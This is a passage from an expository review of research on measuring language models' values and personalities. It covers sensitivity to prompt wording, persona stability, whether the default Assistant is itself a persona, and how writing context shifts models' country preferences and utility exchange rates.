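Paraphrasing a question can change the results. AceGPT-7B had refused to say how important God was, so the researchers at first asked about "the role of God" instead. With that wording, the question had the highest median ratio of the ten questions, at 1.45. When they restored the original wording, the median fell to 0.95.

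### Wording compared with persona

Noise can be compared with the spread between models, or with the effect of something that ought to change the answers. In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) used personas for the second comparison. They combined five fictional people with five versions each of the persona's wording, the task instruction, the questionnaire item and the symbols for the answer options (such as 1–5 or A–E), which gave 5⁵, or 3,125, prompts per item. Thirteen open models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters answered two personality questionnaires, the Big Five Inventory and the Short Dark Triad, which covers narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy.

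The researchers recorded the probability of each point on the five-point scale instead of taking one answer per prompt. They measured the distance between two sets of probabilities as how far, in scale steps, probability would have to shift to turn one set into the other. For a fixed persona and Big Five item, the probabilities from two supposedly equivalent prompts differed by an average of 0.5 to 1.05 steps, depending on the model.

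They then calculated how much of the variation each component explains:

artefact share = A / (A + P)

P is the proportion that the choice of persona explains, and A is the sum of the proportions for the other four components. A share above 50% means that supposedly irrelevant changes explain more than the choice of persona does. On the Big Five, the share was above 50% for most items in most models. Personas had more influence in the larger models, but some items exceeded 50% even at 14 billion parameters. On the Short Dark Triad, the median share was between 80% and 100% for most models. Task instructions and option symbols generally had the largest effects.

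Some rewordings of the personas change their content. In the original text, one persona, Antonia Crockett, sometimes procrastinates on financial reviews. One rewording gives her "financial struggles" and "the heavy weight of economic pressure", which would be a good reason to report more worry. These changes don't explain the main result, though, because rewording the personas and items usually had the smallest effects, and labelling the options A to E gives no persona a reason to become more extraverted.

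The choice of personas matters more, because the artefact share depends on P, and P would grow if the five people differed more sharply. Schwager and colleagues acknowledge that their personas may contain too little information about the traits being measured, which could help explain the very high shares on the Short Dark Triad. The 80–100% figure therefore applies to these personas, questionnaires and small models, and may not apply to large models or to questions about values.

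The scoring method may also cause some of the apparent sensitivity to wording. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave seven models factual and reasoning questions in 12 prompt formats in *Flaw or Artifact?*. With conventional scoring, which compares the probabilities of the answer options, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 on a set of science questions had a standard deviation of 0.28 across formats. The standard deviation fell to 0.005 when a second model judged whether the written answers were correct.

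Value questions have no correct answer for a judge to check, so this remedy can't be applied directly. Schwager and colleagues have some evidence against a purely technical explanation. Qwen3-8B gave only about 0.1% of its probability to anything other than the permitted symbols, yet its answers still moved by 0.63 of a step on the Big Five. But the study too relied on probabilities, which can differ from what a model would write in full.

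### Why studies disagree about consistency

In *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) tested GPT-4o and several open models with at least 34 billion parameters on about 8,000 questions. They compared answers across paraphrases, related questions on the same topic, multiple-choice and open-ended formats, and translations into four languages. The models were fairly consistent on all four measures, though less so on controversial topics such as euthanasia than on uncontroversial ones such as Thanksgiving.

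The researchers also gave the paraphrases and related questions to 165 people. On an inconsistency scale where 0 means identical answers, people averaged 0.29 on the related questions and Llama 3 scored 0.19. The comparison somewhat favours the models, because the researchers could record small shifts in a model's probabilities but only a plain answer from each person.

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion with five large models, including GPT-4o. On 180 survey questions, they reversed the order of the options or asked for the full text of an option instead of its number. Either change often moved the average rating by more than the standard deviation between countries on the same questions, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

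The models also judged 600 pairs of job application letters, rewritten to express opposite cultural values such as individualism and collectivism. The models' ratings changed depending on the number of points on the scale, whether they were asked for reasons, and whether they answered as a hiring manager, a career coach or a job applicant.

Moore and colleagues compared models with individual people, who are not very consistent themselves, while Khan and colleagues compared them with the distance between national averages, which tend to be close together. On a four-point scale, 0.114 is about a third of a step. A model could therefore be as consistent as a person and still shift by more than the typical distance between countries.

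They also disagreed about what counts as the same question. Moore and colleagues checked their English paraphrases by hand and removed three that subtly changed the meaning. One replaced whether the government "should" offer undocumented immigrants a path to citizenship with whether doing so is its "responsibility". Khan and colleagues assumed that the three job roles should not change how a letter is viewed. But the hiring manager in their prompt works for "an organization focused on improvement and progress", which is a reason to prefer a forward-looking applicant. The other two prompts contain no such phrase. The role also made more difference to long-term orientation than to any other cultural dimension.

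The table applies the test of whether a person with settled values would have a reason to answer differently.

| Change to the prompt | Study | Is there a reason to answer differently? |
|---|---|---|
| "In your view" replaces "Do you think" | Moore and colleagues | No |
| Options appear in reverse order | Khan and colleagues | No |
| Letters replace numbers as option symbols | Schwager and colleagues | No |
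| The prompt asks for a decisive answer | Nguyen and Ahmad | Perhaps, in how strongly to answer |
| "No preference" becomes an option | Khan and colleagues | Yes, for anyone close to indifferent |
| A job applicant replaces the hiring manager | Khan and colleagues | Yes, given the manager's employer |
| "Should be legalized" replaces "morally acceptable" | Moore and colleagues | Yes, since law and morality can differ |

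This accounts for part of the disagreement, but the models changed their answers even when the options were reversed, which gives no one a reason to change an answer. The number of options may explain some of the remaining disagreement. Moore and colleagues mostly used yes-or-no questions, where a slight shift in leaning often doesn't change the answer, while Khan and colleagues used scales with four or more points. Du and colleagues found their small models more consistent when choosing between two actions than on the six-point PVQ-40, and suspect the number of options is why.

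Mazeika and colleagues reported from forced choices that GPT-4o values lives in some countries more than in others. Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare saving a life in each of 11 countries, with and without a "No preference" option. It chose that option for every pair when it was available, but ranked the countries unequally when it wasn't. The two results are compatible, because someone with a very slight leaning would also pick the neutral option when it is available and reveal the leaning when it isn't. But a forced choice can't show whether the leaning is strong enough to matter in any other setting.

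Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, tested such differences in method. Hung measured eight recent models' preferences over 15 outcomes that might matter to an AI system, such as shutdown or losing its memory between conversations. The five methods included forced choices, exchange rates between outcomes, and the penalty at which a model stops collecting points. Of the variance between models' preferences, 87.6% depended on the method and 12.4% held across methods. In simulated data where the method had no effect, the share that depended on the method rarely exceeded 36.5%, so chance is unlikely to explain the 87.6%. Three of the eight models, including Claude Opus 4.8, gave too few usable answers, so these percentages describe the other five.

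Hung estimates, by the same logic as the reliability formula, that a study would need about 38 methods for a reliability of 0.80. But different methods, unlike paraphrases, can measure different things. A model can prefer one outcome to another and still be unwilling to give up many points for it, just as a person can prefer a window seat but refuse to pay extra. An average over 38 methods would be repeatable, but it would combine the direction of a preference with its strength.

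## How values shift when a model is given a persona

A monk and a hedge-fund manager have different priorities, so a model that plays both personas convincingly should produce two different value profiles. In 2024, two research teams tested how far models do this. One found that assigned personas were unstable, and the other that they made surprisingly little difference.

### Two findings from 2024

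In *Stick to your Role!*, Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2024) tested 21 models, including two versions of GPT-3.5 and six of Llama 2. They told each model to answer as one of 60 characters from Tolkien's books, such as Gandalf or Sauron, or as one of 50 famous people, such as Marilyn Monroe or Nelson Mandela. A second copy of the model then played a user and started a conversation about a joke, a poem, a point of grammar, the Battle of Hastings or a game of chess. After three messages, the tested model answered the PVQ-40 in character.

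If a model keeps its personas distinct, they should keep their order on each value when the topic changes. For example, a few lines about chess or grammar should not change whether Gandalf values tradition more than another character does. The researchers measured this as rank-order stability, ranking personas instead of models and averaging over the ten values. The best model, Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, scored 0.43 for the Tolkien characters and 0.50 for the famous people, while the two versions of GPT-3.5 scored 0.15 and 0.20 for the Tolkien characters. People kept their order better even over several years, with stability of 0.57 between the ages of 10 and 12 and 0.66 between 20 and 28 in two studies that the researchers used for comparison.

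In *Inertia in Moral and Value Judgments of Large Language Models*, Lee, Lee and Cho (2024) gave seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, 200 random personas per questionnaire. They drew each persona's age, sex, income, education, occupation, ethnic group, religion and country separately, so some combinations were unusual, such as a divorced Muslim farm owner born in Macao and living in Italy. The models answered a revised version of Schwartz's questionnaire and the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which covers harm, fairness, loyalty to one's group, authority and purity.

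On average, about 60% of the answers fell on a single option of the six-point scale, whoever the model was playing. To compare topics, Lee and colleagues calculated an inertia index:

inertia = 1 − H / log₂ 6

H is the entropy of the answers, which measures how evenly they spread over the six options. The index is 1 if every persona picks the same option, 0.61 if the personas split evenly between two options, and 0 if all six options are equally common. Fairness scored 0.50 and harm 0.46, while loyalty, authority and purity scored between 0.17 and 0.20. The order of the values barely changed when the researchers added personas. The rank correlation between each model's order with and without personas was between 0.90 and 0.98.

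Some of the supporting checks are weaker than they appear. Three separate sets of 200 personas gave results that correlated at about 0.99. The researchers took this as evidence that the pattern comes from the models, but averages over 200 random personas from the same pool would agree closely even if the individual personas differed a great deal. When the researchers shuffled the order of the questions, the centred score for fairness rose from −0.29 to +0.04 and the score for authority from −0.54 to −0.08. The broad preference for avoiding harm remained, but the finer ranking seems to depend partly on question order.

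Both findings can be true because ipsative stability can occur without rank-order stability. A monk may score higher than a pirate on Benevolence in one topic and lower in another, while each still puts Benevolence first among its own values. In that case, the personas share a stable profile, and the differences between them are small and unreliable.

Kovač and colleagues found direct evidence of this in Mixtral. As they lengthened the conversations from 3 messages to 43, rank-order stability among the Tolkien characters fell from 0.42 to about 0.16, but each character's own ordering of values stayed as stable as before. The characters also moved closer to a neutral profile, measured with no persona and no conversation, as the conversations grew longer. This explains how the two findings can both be true, but the researchers ran the test only on Mixtral, which is now old, so it doesn't show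 that current models drift in the same way.

### Averaging coherent personas

People who score high on one value tend to score high on its neighbours in Schwartz's circle of values and low on those opposite it. Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, asked whether models' answers follow the same pattern. They gave six models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B, a 57-item questionnaire that divides the circle into 19 narrower values. Each model completed it 300 times under each of five prompts, at two temperatures.

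For each set of 300, the researchers drew a map of the 19 values on which strongly correlated values lie close together. They measured its misfit by adding up the squared distances between this map and one based on 53,472 people from 49 cultural groups. Prompts with no persona gave misfits between 0.42 and 0.92, depending on the model and temperature. The "Value Anchor" prompt, which told the model to answer as a person with one priority, such as "obeying all rules and laws", cut the misfit to between 0.10 and 0.23. Prompts that assigned only a name gave misfits between 0.12 and 0.71.

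The poor result for the plain prompt is less surprising given that correlations between values need respondents who differ, and 300 runs of one prompt differ by little more than chance. One person who filled in the form 300 times might not reproduce the human map either. A more telling problem, also found by Rozen and colleagues, is that some models under the plain prompt gave inconsistent answers to different questions about the same value.

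The effect of the anchor is more informative, because the prompt names only one of the 19 values. The anchored value scored highest, its neighbours on the circle came next, and the values on the opposite side scored lowest. In five of the six models, the scores roughly followed a sine wave around the circle. The models therefore produced a coherent profile from a single named value.

This regularity has an awkward consequence for averages. If the wave were exact, the score of value i for a persona anchored on value j would be:

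score(i, j) = a(i) + h × cos(angle between i and j on the circle)

Here a(i) is the part that all the personas share, and h is the strength of the anchor. Averaging over anchors spaced evenly around the circle cancels the cosines and leaves only a(i). The next table shows this for four values about a quarter of the circle apart, with h = 1 and a(i) = 0.

| Anchor | Benevolence | Stimulation | Power | Security |
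|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | +1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Stimulation | 0 | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Power | −1 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| Security | 0 | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Average | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If a(i) were zero, the average would have no clear first or last priority, even though every persona has both. In the real data a(i) wasn't zero, and averaged over all the anchors, the models ranked the values much as people do on average, with care for others near the top and dominance near the bottom. A reader who saw only that average would picture a kindly, conventional respondent, without knowing that one of the personas put power first. Witte and colleagues' complaint that national averages describe a fictitious middle individual applies here too.

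### What a persona prompt changes

Some details of a persona change the answers far more than others. Lee and colleagues measured the effect of religion, ethnic group and sex in three models, using Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. Religion had a large effect on Tradition (d = 1.42), where averages ranged from 2.48 for personas without a religion to 4.32 for Orthodox ones. Religion had a small effect on Universalism (d = 0.32), and sex had almost no effect on any value. The researchers warn that the models may be repeating a stereotype of Orthodox believers.

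Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested richer personas in *The Chameleon's Limit*. They wrote 1,144, each with 26 attributes such as age, country, hobbies and political views, and had eight models answer a personality questionnaire and judge 131 moral scenarios as each persona. Political ideology explained at most 0.5% of the variance in any model's moral judgements, so whether a persona was conservative or progressive made almost no difference. The study had no human answers to these scenarios, so it can't show how much difference ideology should have made.

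The personality results went to the other extreme. Each persona specified a low, neutral or high level of each trait. In every model that followed these levels closely, the high and low groups were more than 6 standard deviations apart, and in Qwen3-32B they were 13.7 apart. Xiao and colleagues compare this with human research, where differences between groups are usually 0.1 to 0.5 and a difference of 2 counts as huge. That comparison is a little unfair, because the high and low groups are extreme by design. But if psychologists compared the top and bottom thirds of scorers on a normally distributed trait, the difference would be about 4, which is still smaller than the gap in these models.

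A persona seems to have most influence when the prompt names something close to the topic of the questions. A model told that its persona is highly extraverted gives extraverted answers to nearly everything on the questionnaire. If the prompt mentions political views among 25 other attributes and the question is about a moral dilemma, the model mostly answers as it would without the persona. When Xiao and colleagues increased the number of personas from 50 to 1,100, the range of personalities grew slowly and stayed well short of the human range. They tested no general-purpose models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so larger systems may use more of a long description.

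### Why two studies disagree about personas and models

If personas matter much more in one test than in another, the share of variance they explain should also differ between tests. Two studies from 2026 illustrate this, although neither measured values.

*Stable Personas* (Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models either no persona or that of an adult with strong, moderate or few symptoms of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Each model rated its own symptoms on a 12-item scale scored from 0 to 36 and described a typical workday. Three models then rated the descriptions for the same symptoms without seeing the persona.

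Roytburg and Ippolito (2026), in *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, studied popularity instead. They built small simulated social networks in which models wrote posts and commented on each other's. The personas came from Moltbook, a real social platform for AI agents, and consisted of an agent's name, short biography and a few old posts. They measured popularity by the number of comments each agent received per post.

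| | Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues | Roytburg and Ippolito |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | ADHD symptom score | Comments received per post |
| Personas | Strong, moderate or few symptoms, or none | Agents from Moltbook |
| Models | Seven, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT 5.1 | Five open models, in networks of two, three or four |
| Share explained by persona | 92.3% (self-rated), 89.5% (rated by others) | 8.6%, 7.0% and 5.6% with two, three and four models |
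| Share explained by model | 0.3% (self-rated), 2.6% (rated by others) | 10.2%, 15.6% and 31.7% with two, three and four models |

These figures differ mostly because the teams chose to compare different things. An ADHD persona includes a statement that it frequently struggles to maintain attention, and the scale includes items on attention. The average self-rating rose from 1.2 for personas with few symptoms to 29.0 for those with strong ones, which covers most of the scale. A Moltbook biography, however, doesn't specify how many comments the agent's posts should attract.

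More extreme personas lower the between-model share even when the models differ as much as before. In the ADHD data from Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues, the model has a negligible influence on ratings when three strongly worded personas are included, but the largest influence when they are left out. With no persona assigned, Claude rated itself 17.9 on average and DeepSeek V3.2 rated itself 7.9. The published averages and standard deviations for this condition alone give a between-model share of about 53% for self-ratings and 63% for ratings by others.

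The model's 0.3% share counts only constant differences, such as one model scoring 2 points higher as every persona, and leaves out interactions between model and persona. DeepSeek, for example, had the lowest self-rating of the seven models with no persona but the second highest as the persona with strong symptoms. A persona's effect on one model may therefore not transfer to another.

The choice of models also affects the result. Roytburg and Ippolito repeated their analysis with one model left out at a time. In the networks of two models, leaving out GLM-4 reduced the share explained by the model to 2.3%, compared with 13.3% for the persona. Leaving out Magistral raised the model's share to 25.2%, compared with 9.2% for the persona. When they predicted held-out data, model and persona each accounted for 7% in the networks of two, but the model accounted for far more in the networks of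 four. The general claim that the model matters more than the persona therefore depends on which models and personas were sampled.

### A country as user, persona or forecast

Researchers often use personas to elicit a country's values from a model, and the wording of the request matters a good deal. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, compared four ways of asking 101 questions from the World Values Survey, across 13 combinations of language and country. The first prompt used only the local language. The others added "I am from Jordan", "Answer as if you are from Jordan", or "How do you think someone from Jordan would answer?"

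The researchers put the questions to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B, and compared each answer with the same model's answer to the question in English with no country mentioned. The shift is the distance between the two answers on a scale from 0 to 1. The gain is how much closer the answer came to those of survey respondents from the country, and a negative gain means it moved further from them.

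| Prompt | GPT-5.4 shift | GPT-5.4 gain | Claude shift | Claude gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local language only | 0.137 | −0.005 | 0.105 | −0.010 |
| User's country | 0.166 | 0.007 | 0.150 | 0.018 |
| Country persona | 0.193 | 0.031 | 0.192 | 0.019 |
| Forecast | 0.261 | 0.073 | 0.209 | 0.019 |

In all four models, the persona shifted the answers more than a statement about the user's country did, and the forecast shifted them most. The statement about the user's country leaves the Assistant persona in place, so its effect shows the Assistant adapting to the person it is talking to. That effect was only slightly larger than the effect of changing the language. For GPT-5.4 and Gemini, the forecast also matched real respondents more closely than the persona did in all 13 combinations. The gains were largest on religion and small or negative on many questions about trust in institutions.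 They were also smaller for Britain, Canada and the United States than for countries such as Jordan and Egypt, whose respondents' answers differ more from the models' usual ones.

GPT-5.4 thus predicted Jordanians' answers better than it reproduced them when answering as a Jordanian. Some of its default answers apparently carried over into the persona, much as the inertia described by Lee and colleagues would predict. But the design allows other explanations. Every prompt, including the forecast, ended by telling the model to pick the option closest to "your view" if it was unsure. Each model also answered each version of a question only once, so part of every shift is chance. And since a single answer can't match a country's whole range of opinion, even a perfect forecaster's answers would differ somewhat from the survey results.

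### Is an assigned persona only an act?

Someone could object that in every persona experiment, the variation between assigned personas measures the model's acting skill rather than its values. If a model answers as Sauron and scores high on Power, the score shows that it can recognize the character and imitate him, just as an actor can play Macbeth well without wanting to murder a king. On this view, a profile of the model's values should use only answers given with no persona assigned.

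Several of the results fit this view. The personalities in Xiao and colleagues' study were so exaggerated that they look like caricatures, and Mixtral's portrayals of Tolkien characters weakened as the conversation went on. A model can also rate itself in character just by consulting its instructions. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues held 18-turn conversations with their personas. Those with strong symptoms rated themselves 28.2 at turn 6 and 28.4 at turn 18, while the ratings of what they wrote fell from 17.5 to 14.0. The researchers add that the conversation may have moved to topics where symptoms had less chance to show.

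The usual reply is that the default Assistant is a persona too, which fits Marks and colleagues' account of post-training. Kovač and colleagues cite a similar idea from Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, that a model always plays a character that depends on the context. If that is right, a test with no assigned persona still measures the values of one particular character, and its score needs the label "Assistant" just as a score for the Sauron persona needs the label "Sauron".

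The Assistant's self-description can also be a poor match for what it writes. With no persona assigned, the seven models in the ADHD study rated themselves 14.7 on average, but their accounts of a workday scored only 2.2. A gap between self-report and behaviour therefore can't distinguish an acted character from a real one, unless the Assistant also counts as an acted character.

Even if the Assistant is a persona, it may not be on the same footing as every other character. Developers train the model extensively to play it, whereas Sauron gets one line of instructions. Kovač and colleagues found that their characters' values drifted towards the profile the model had without a persona, and nothing in their results suggests a drift in the other direction. The Assistant could therefore be the persona the network returns to.

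This dispute hardly matters for predicting what users will read. If a company sells a companion app with a jealous, controlling character, the values in that character's replies affect users whether or not the model is acting. The company should therefore measure that character, and would learn little from the Assistant's profile. Researchers comparing models need only give them all the same persona. The dispute becomes serious only when a researcher claims that a model has certain values and has to decide which answers count.

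Researchers could inform that decision by giving the Assistant and the assigned personas the same tests. One test would check whether a persona's stated values carry over to choices that its instructions don't mention. Kovač and colleagues had the Tolkien characters decide how many silver coins to give a beggar. Characters who scored higher on Benevolence tended to give more, but the correlation was below 0.3 even for Mixtral. This is weak evidence that stated values affect choices, and it is hard to interpret without the equivalent correlation for the Assistant.

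A second test would compare a persona's answers with the model's forecasts of them. A researcher would ask the model how Sauron would answer, then ask it to answer as Sauron. If the two always agree, the persona's answers contain nothing beyond the model's knowledge of the character. The researcher could also ask how a typical AI assistant would answer and compare that forecast with the Assistant's own answers. If the Assistant departs from the forecast in consistent ways and Sauron doesn't, there is some reason to treat them differently. Researchers could also make the choices seem more consequential, such as by giving the model tools that appear to have real effects, and see whether the Assistant's or Sauron's choices change. Signals inside the network may help as well. Xiao and colleagues cite work that found a signal that predicts when a persona will drift.

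All these tests favour the Assistant, because it has had so much more training. A fairer comparison would start with two copies of a network before post-training, then train one to be the usual Assistant and the other, just as thoroughly, to be a character with different values. Xiao and colleagues included models with extra training for role-play, but that training covered many characters, so no single character was trained as much as the Assistant. If the second character kept its values through long conversations and choices that required a sacrifice as well as the Assistant did, the objection that the model is only acting would apply equally to both.

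## How values shift with the task when no persona is assigned

Most people who use a chat model ask it to correct a paragraph, explain a battle or draft a post without assigning it a character, and it answers as the Assistant persona. If its value scores still change with the task, then a profile of the Assistant is also an average, taken over tasks instead of characters.

### A superposition of perspectives

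In *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives*, Kovač, Sawayama and colleagues (2023) tested whether the values expressed by GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, changed with context. They gave it Schwartz's portrait questionnaire and varied only the text around the questions. In one experiment, a second model played a user and chatted with GPT-3.5 about chess, history, poetry, grammar or jokes before the questions were asked. In another, the questions appeared as chat messages, as a configuration file, or as Python, C++ or LaTeX code. In a third, each question followed the opening paragraph of a Wikipedia article on a music genre, such as jazz or gospel.

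The conversations and the formats each caused statistically significant changes in the scores on all ten values, and the music paragraphs did so for all but Power. For example, asking in C++ code instead of a chat lowered Benevolence, Universalism and Self-Direction. Each questionnaire was run with 50 random orders of the answer options, so even a small shift could be significant. But the researchers judged many of the shifts to be larger than those psychologists have found in people over eight years of early adulthood.

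*Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives* concludes that a model isn't like an individual and calls it a "superposition of perspectives". The term comes from quantum physics, where a particle can be in a combination of several states until a measurement yields one of them. For a model, it means that the trained network can write from many points of view, and that every answer comes from one that the prompt brings out. A perspective is broader than a persona, since computer code written by thousands of people has a typical style and content but no single character behind it.

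The physics analogy doesn't predict how far a particular context will move a particular value, so researchers have to measure that. GPT-3.5 is now too old to represent current models.

### The same choice in five settings

In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) replaced the unrelated chatter with ordinary writing tasks. Five models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Mistral Small 4, Qwen3-30B, and the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3) made over 1.2 million choices between two options. The deployment context was a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay, a video blog script, or a "neutral" setting that named no publication.

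The instructions around the choice varied with the task, and Trhlik and colleagues list them on their results page. The Reddit prompt began "You are writing a Reddit post" and ended "Write a Reddit post arguing your position and declare which option you prefer." The neutral prompt had no opening line and ended "Write a comparison and declare which option you prefer." The model could write up to 768 tokens before it named its choice.

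One experiment covered 15 countries, seven from the Global North and eight from the Global South. Four of the six questions were matters of taste: which country has better vibes, more beautiful people, cooler people or a more interesting culture. The other two, on democracy and life expectancy, have more or less objective answers. Each model compared every pair of countries in both orders, 20 times in each setting.

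Five models, six questions and ten ways to pair the five settings gave 300 comparisons. For each one, the researchers used a Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test, which compares a model's choice between, say, France and Kenya in a news article with its choice between the same two countries in a vlog, does the same for all 105 pairs of countries, and pools the results. The choices differed significantly in 111 of the 300 comparisons (37%), whereas chance would produce about 15. Claude was the most sensitive model, with significant differences in 33 of its 60 comparisons, and the smaller Llama was the least, with 15. The true number of differences may be higher, because shifts in opposite directions can cancel out in the pooled result.

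A statistically significant difference can still be small, so the researchers measured its size by subtracting the average rank of the Northern countries from that of the Southern ones. The gap is 7.5 if a model ranks every Northern country above every Southern one, and 0 if the two groups have the same average rank. The table gives this gap for the larger Llama.

| Setting | Gap on matters of taste | Gap on objective traits |
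|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2.68 | 7.50 |
| News article | 2.61 | 7.50 |
| Reddit post | 2.21 | 7.50 |
| School essay | 2.21 | 7.50 |
| Vlog script | 0.67 | 7.50 |

On matters of taste, this model's preference for the North was four times as large with the neutral prompt as in a vlog script.

Light rewording had much less effect. The researchers repeated the country experiment on the larger Llama with near-synonyms, such as "composing" for "writing", and separately at five lower temperatures.

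| What changed | Comparisons with a significant difference |
|---|---|
| Setting | 22 of 60 (37%) |
| Wording | 3 of 30 (10%) |
| Temperature | 8 of 150 (5%) |

The figure for temperature is what chance would produce, and the figure for wording comes from a single, very mild paraphrase. Schwager and colleagues found large effects from the task instructions and the symbols for the answer options, but this paraphrase changed the instructions only slightly and kept the same symbols. For one model and one kind of question, the comparison shows that the setting matters more than a change of synonyms.

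### How exchange rates between outcomes move

The other experiment used 50 outcomes, ranging from owing someone a dollar to a nuclear war, adapted from the utility study by Mazeika and colleagues. For each setting, Trhlik and colleagues fitted utilities to the model's choices, with "no change" fixed at zero. The exchange rate between two outcomes is the ratio of their utilities. The numbers below are invented.

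| Setting | One death prevented | $1 million received | Exchange rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 3.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| School essay | 3.4 | 0.9 | 3.8 |

In the neutral setting, preventing a death has twice the utility of receiving a million dollars, and in the school essay it has 3.8 times as much. Dividing the larger rate by the smaller gives a shift of about 1.9, which is also the median shift the researchers found between human lives and money across their five settings. The median shift across all pairs of outcomes averaged 2.47 over the models, from 1.69 for the smaller Llama to 3.68 for Claude.

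Trhlik and colleagues add that the amount of money a model values as much as a life can nearly double with the context. This assumes that twice the money has twice the utility. If each extra million dollars adds less utility than the one before, the dollar equivalent of a life changes by more than the ratio of utilities does.

Other features of the ratio can exaggerate the change. When an outcome's utility is close to zero, a drop from 0.2 to 0.02 is enough to multiply every exchange rate with that outcome as its denominator by ten. This may explain why the shift exceeded 38-fold for about one pair in twenty. The zero point can also move. Every utility is measured from "no change", which Mistral ranked much lower in Reddit posts than elsewhere. If "no change" fell by 1 in the neutral row of the table, the two utilities would become 4.0 and 2.5 and the exchange rate would fall from 2.0 to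 1.6, although the model would still choose between lives and money exactly as before.

Some of the shift also seems to develop while the model writes. In Qwen, the median shift was 2.33 when the model wrote its article or post before choosing, but 1.36 when it had to choose at once. The setting still had an effect without the writing, and in the country experiment that effect became easier to detect. Without the writing, the larger Llama gave steadier answers there, and the number of significant comparisons rose from 22 to 41 out of 60. The paraphrase and temperature controls covered only the country experiment, so it is unclear how far a simple rewording would move the exchange rates.

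### What stayed the same across settings

The broad order of outcomes hardly changed between settings. The rank correlation between one model's orderings of the 50 outcomes in two settings averaged 0.96, which is very high ipsative stability. All five models put nuclear war and mass extinction near the bottom whatever they were writing, and they generally ranked saving a life above receiving money, and receiving money above owing it. An outcome moved an average of 2.5 places between settings, and 78% of the 2,500 comparisons of one outcome's rank in two settings showed no significant change.

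The changes mostly involved outcomes of similar value. Among world events, which range from a cure for Alzheimer's disease to nuclear war, the correlation between settings was also 0.96. Among outcomes about human life it was 0.88, and it fell to 0.42 for one model and one pair of settings. Each of the 14 outcomes in this group is a death prevented or a year of healthy life added in one of seven world regions. Some reordering here is harmless, because a model that valued lives equally everywhere would have no fixed regional order. But 24% of the comparisons in this group were significant, too many to attribute to chance.

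Objective traits were also steadier than matters of taste. Averaged over the five models, the gap between North and South changed by 0.4 ranks on objective traits and 1.9 on matters of taste. Objective traits still differed significantly in 31% of comparisons (against 40% for taste), mainly because countries swapped places within the North or within the South.

Free writing changed least. The researchers had nine models write 2,500 texts each on topics from physics to sport, and used automatic classifiers to score the texts for emotions and Big Five personality traits. For each trait, the highest and lowest averages across all models and settings were at most 1.6 percentage points apart, so small shifts changed the order of the models. Across all the emotions and traits, differences between models explained 40% of the variance in the averages, differences between settings explained another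 40%, and interactions between model and setting explained the remaining 20%. Although the classifiers didn't measure values, their results show that context can change how models rank without making any of them write very differently.

The software around a model can matter more than the setting described in a prompt. *PTCBench* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used a personality questionnaire with prompts that mentioned places such as a bar or a workplace. GPT-4o-mini's conscientiousness score typically fell by about 2 points on a scale that goes up to 60. When the same model ran in AutoGen, a framework that turns a model into an agent, the score fell by nearly 20 points for several of the places.

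### The neutral prompt is one more setting

Trhlik and colleagues found that a neutral prompt, which gives no context, showed neither a model's own priorities nor anything close to its average behaviour elsewhere. Researchers who leave out the context usually hope to see one or the other. For the larger Llama, the gap on matters of taste was 2.68 with the neutral prompt, compared with an average of about 1.9 in the other four settings. All five models were more favourable to the North with the neutral prompt than on average across settings.

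The utility experiment gave a similar result. For each setting, the next table shows the average difference between an outcome's rank in that setting and its rank in the other four. These figures are calculated from the published averages for pairs of settings.

| Setting | Average distance from the others, in ranks |
|---|---|
| Reddit post | 3.0 |
| Neutral | 2.7 |
| School essay | 2.3 |
| Vlog script | 2.3 |
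| News article | 2.3 |

The neutral prompt was further from the middle of the other settings than every setting except Reddit, so it did not behave like an average of them. With the neutral prompt, models also wrote formally, hedged more than in any other setting and tended to reach a verdict late. This isn't surprising, because "Write a comparison" is a writing task too, and comparisons are usually formal and cautious.

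Whether the neutral prompt looks unusual depends on the settings it is compared with. Two of the other four were informal, and none involved legal, medical or coding tasks. Compared with legal memos and clinical notes, the neutral prompt might have been close to the average. But whichever settings are chosen, every prompt has some form, and the model responds to it.

A standard test such as the PVQ-40 therefore measures a model in only one setting, however many items it has. This is a serious flaw when someone uses the score to predict what a model will write in a vlog script. It matters less when comparing models, because the neutral prompt moved all five in the same direction, and a shared shift leaves their order intact. An audit of whether a model favours rich countries is more like a prediction than a comparison. In the audit of GPT-4o-mini that the country experiment re-examined, Kerche,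 Zook and Graham found a strong preference for the North and presented it as a built-in feature of generative AI. On matters of taste, three of the five newer models preferred the South overall, and the size of every model's preference depended on the setting.

Trhlik and colleagues recommend that researchers either limit their conclusions to the settings they tested or treat the setting as a variable in the experiment.

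### From a questionnaire to a concrete conflict

Switching from a news article to a vlog script changes the style but not the choice the model has to make. In *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) changed the kind of question instead. They compared the PVQ-40 profiles of ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3 Pro, with the models' responses to 1,440 questions about pairs of opposing values.

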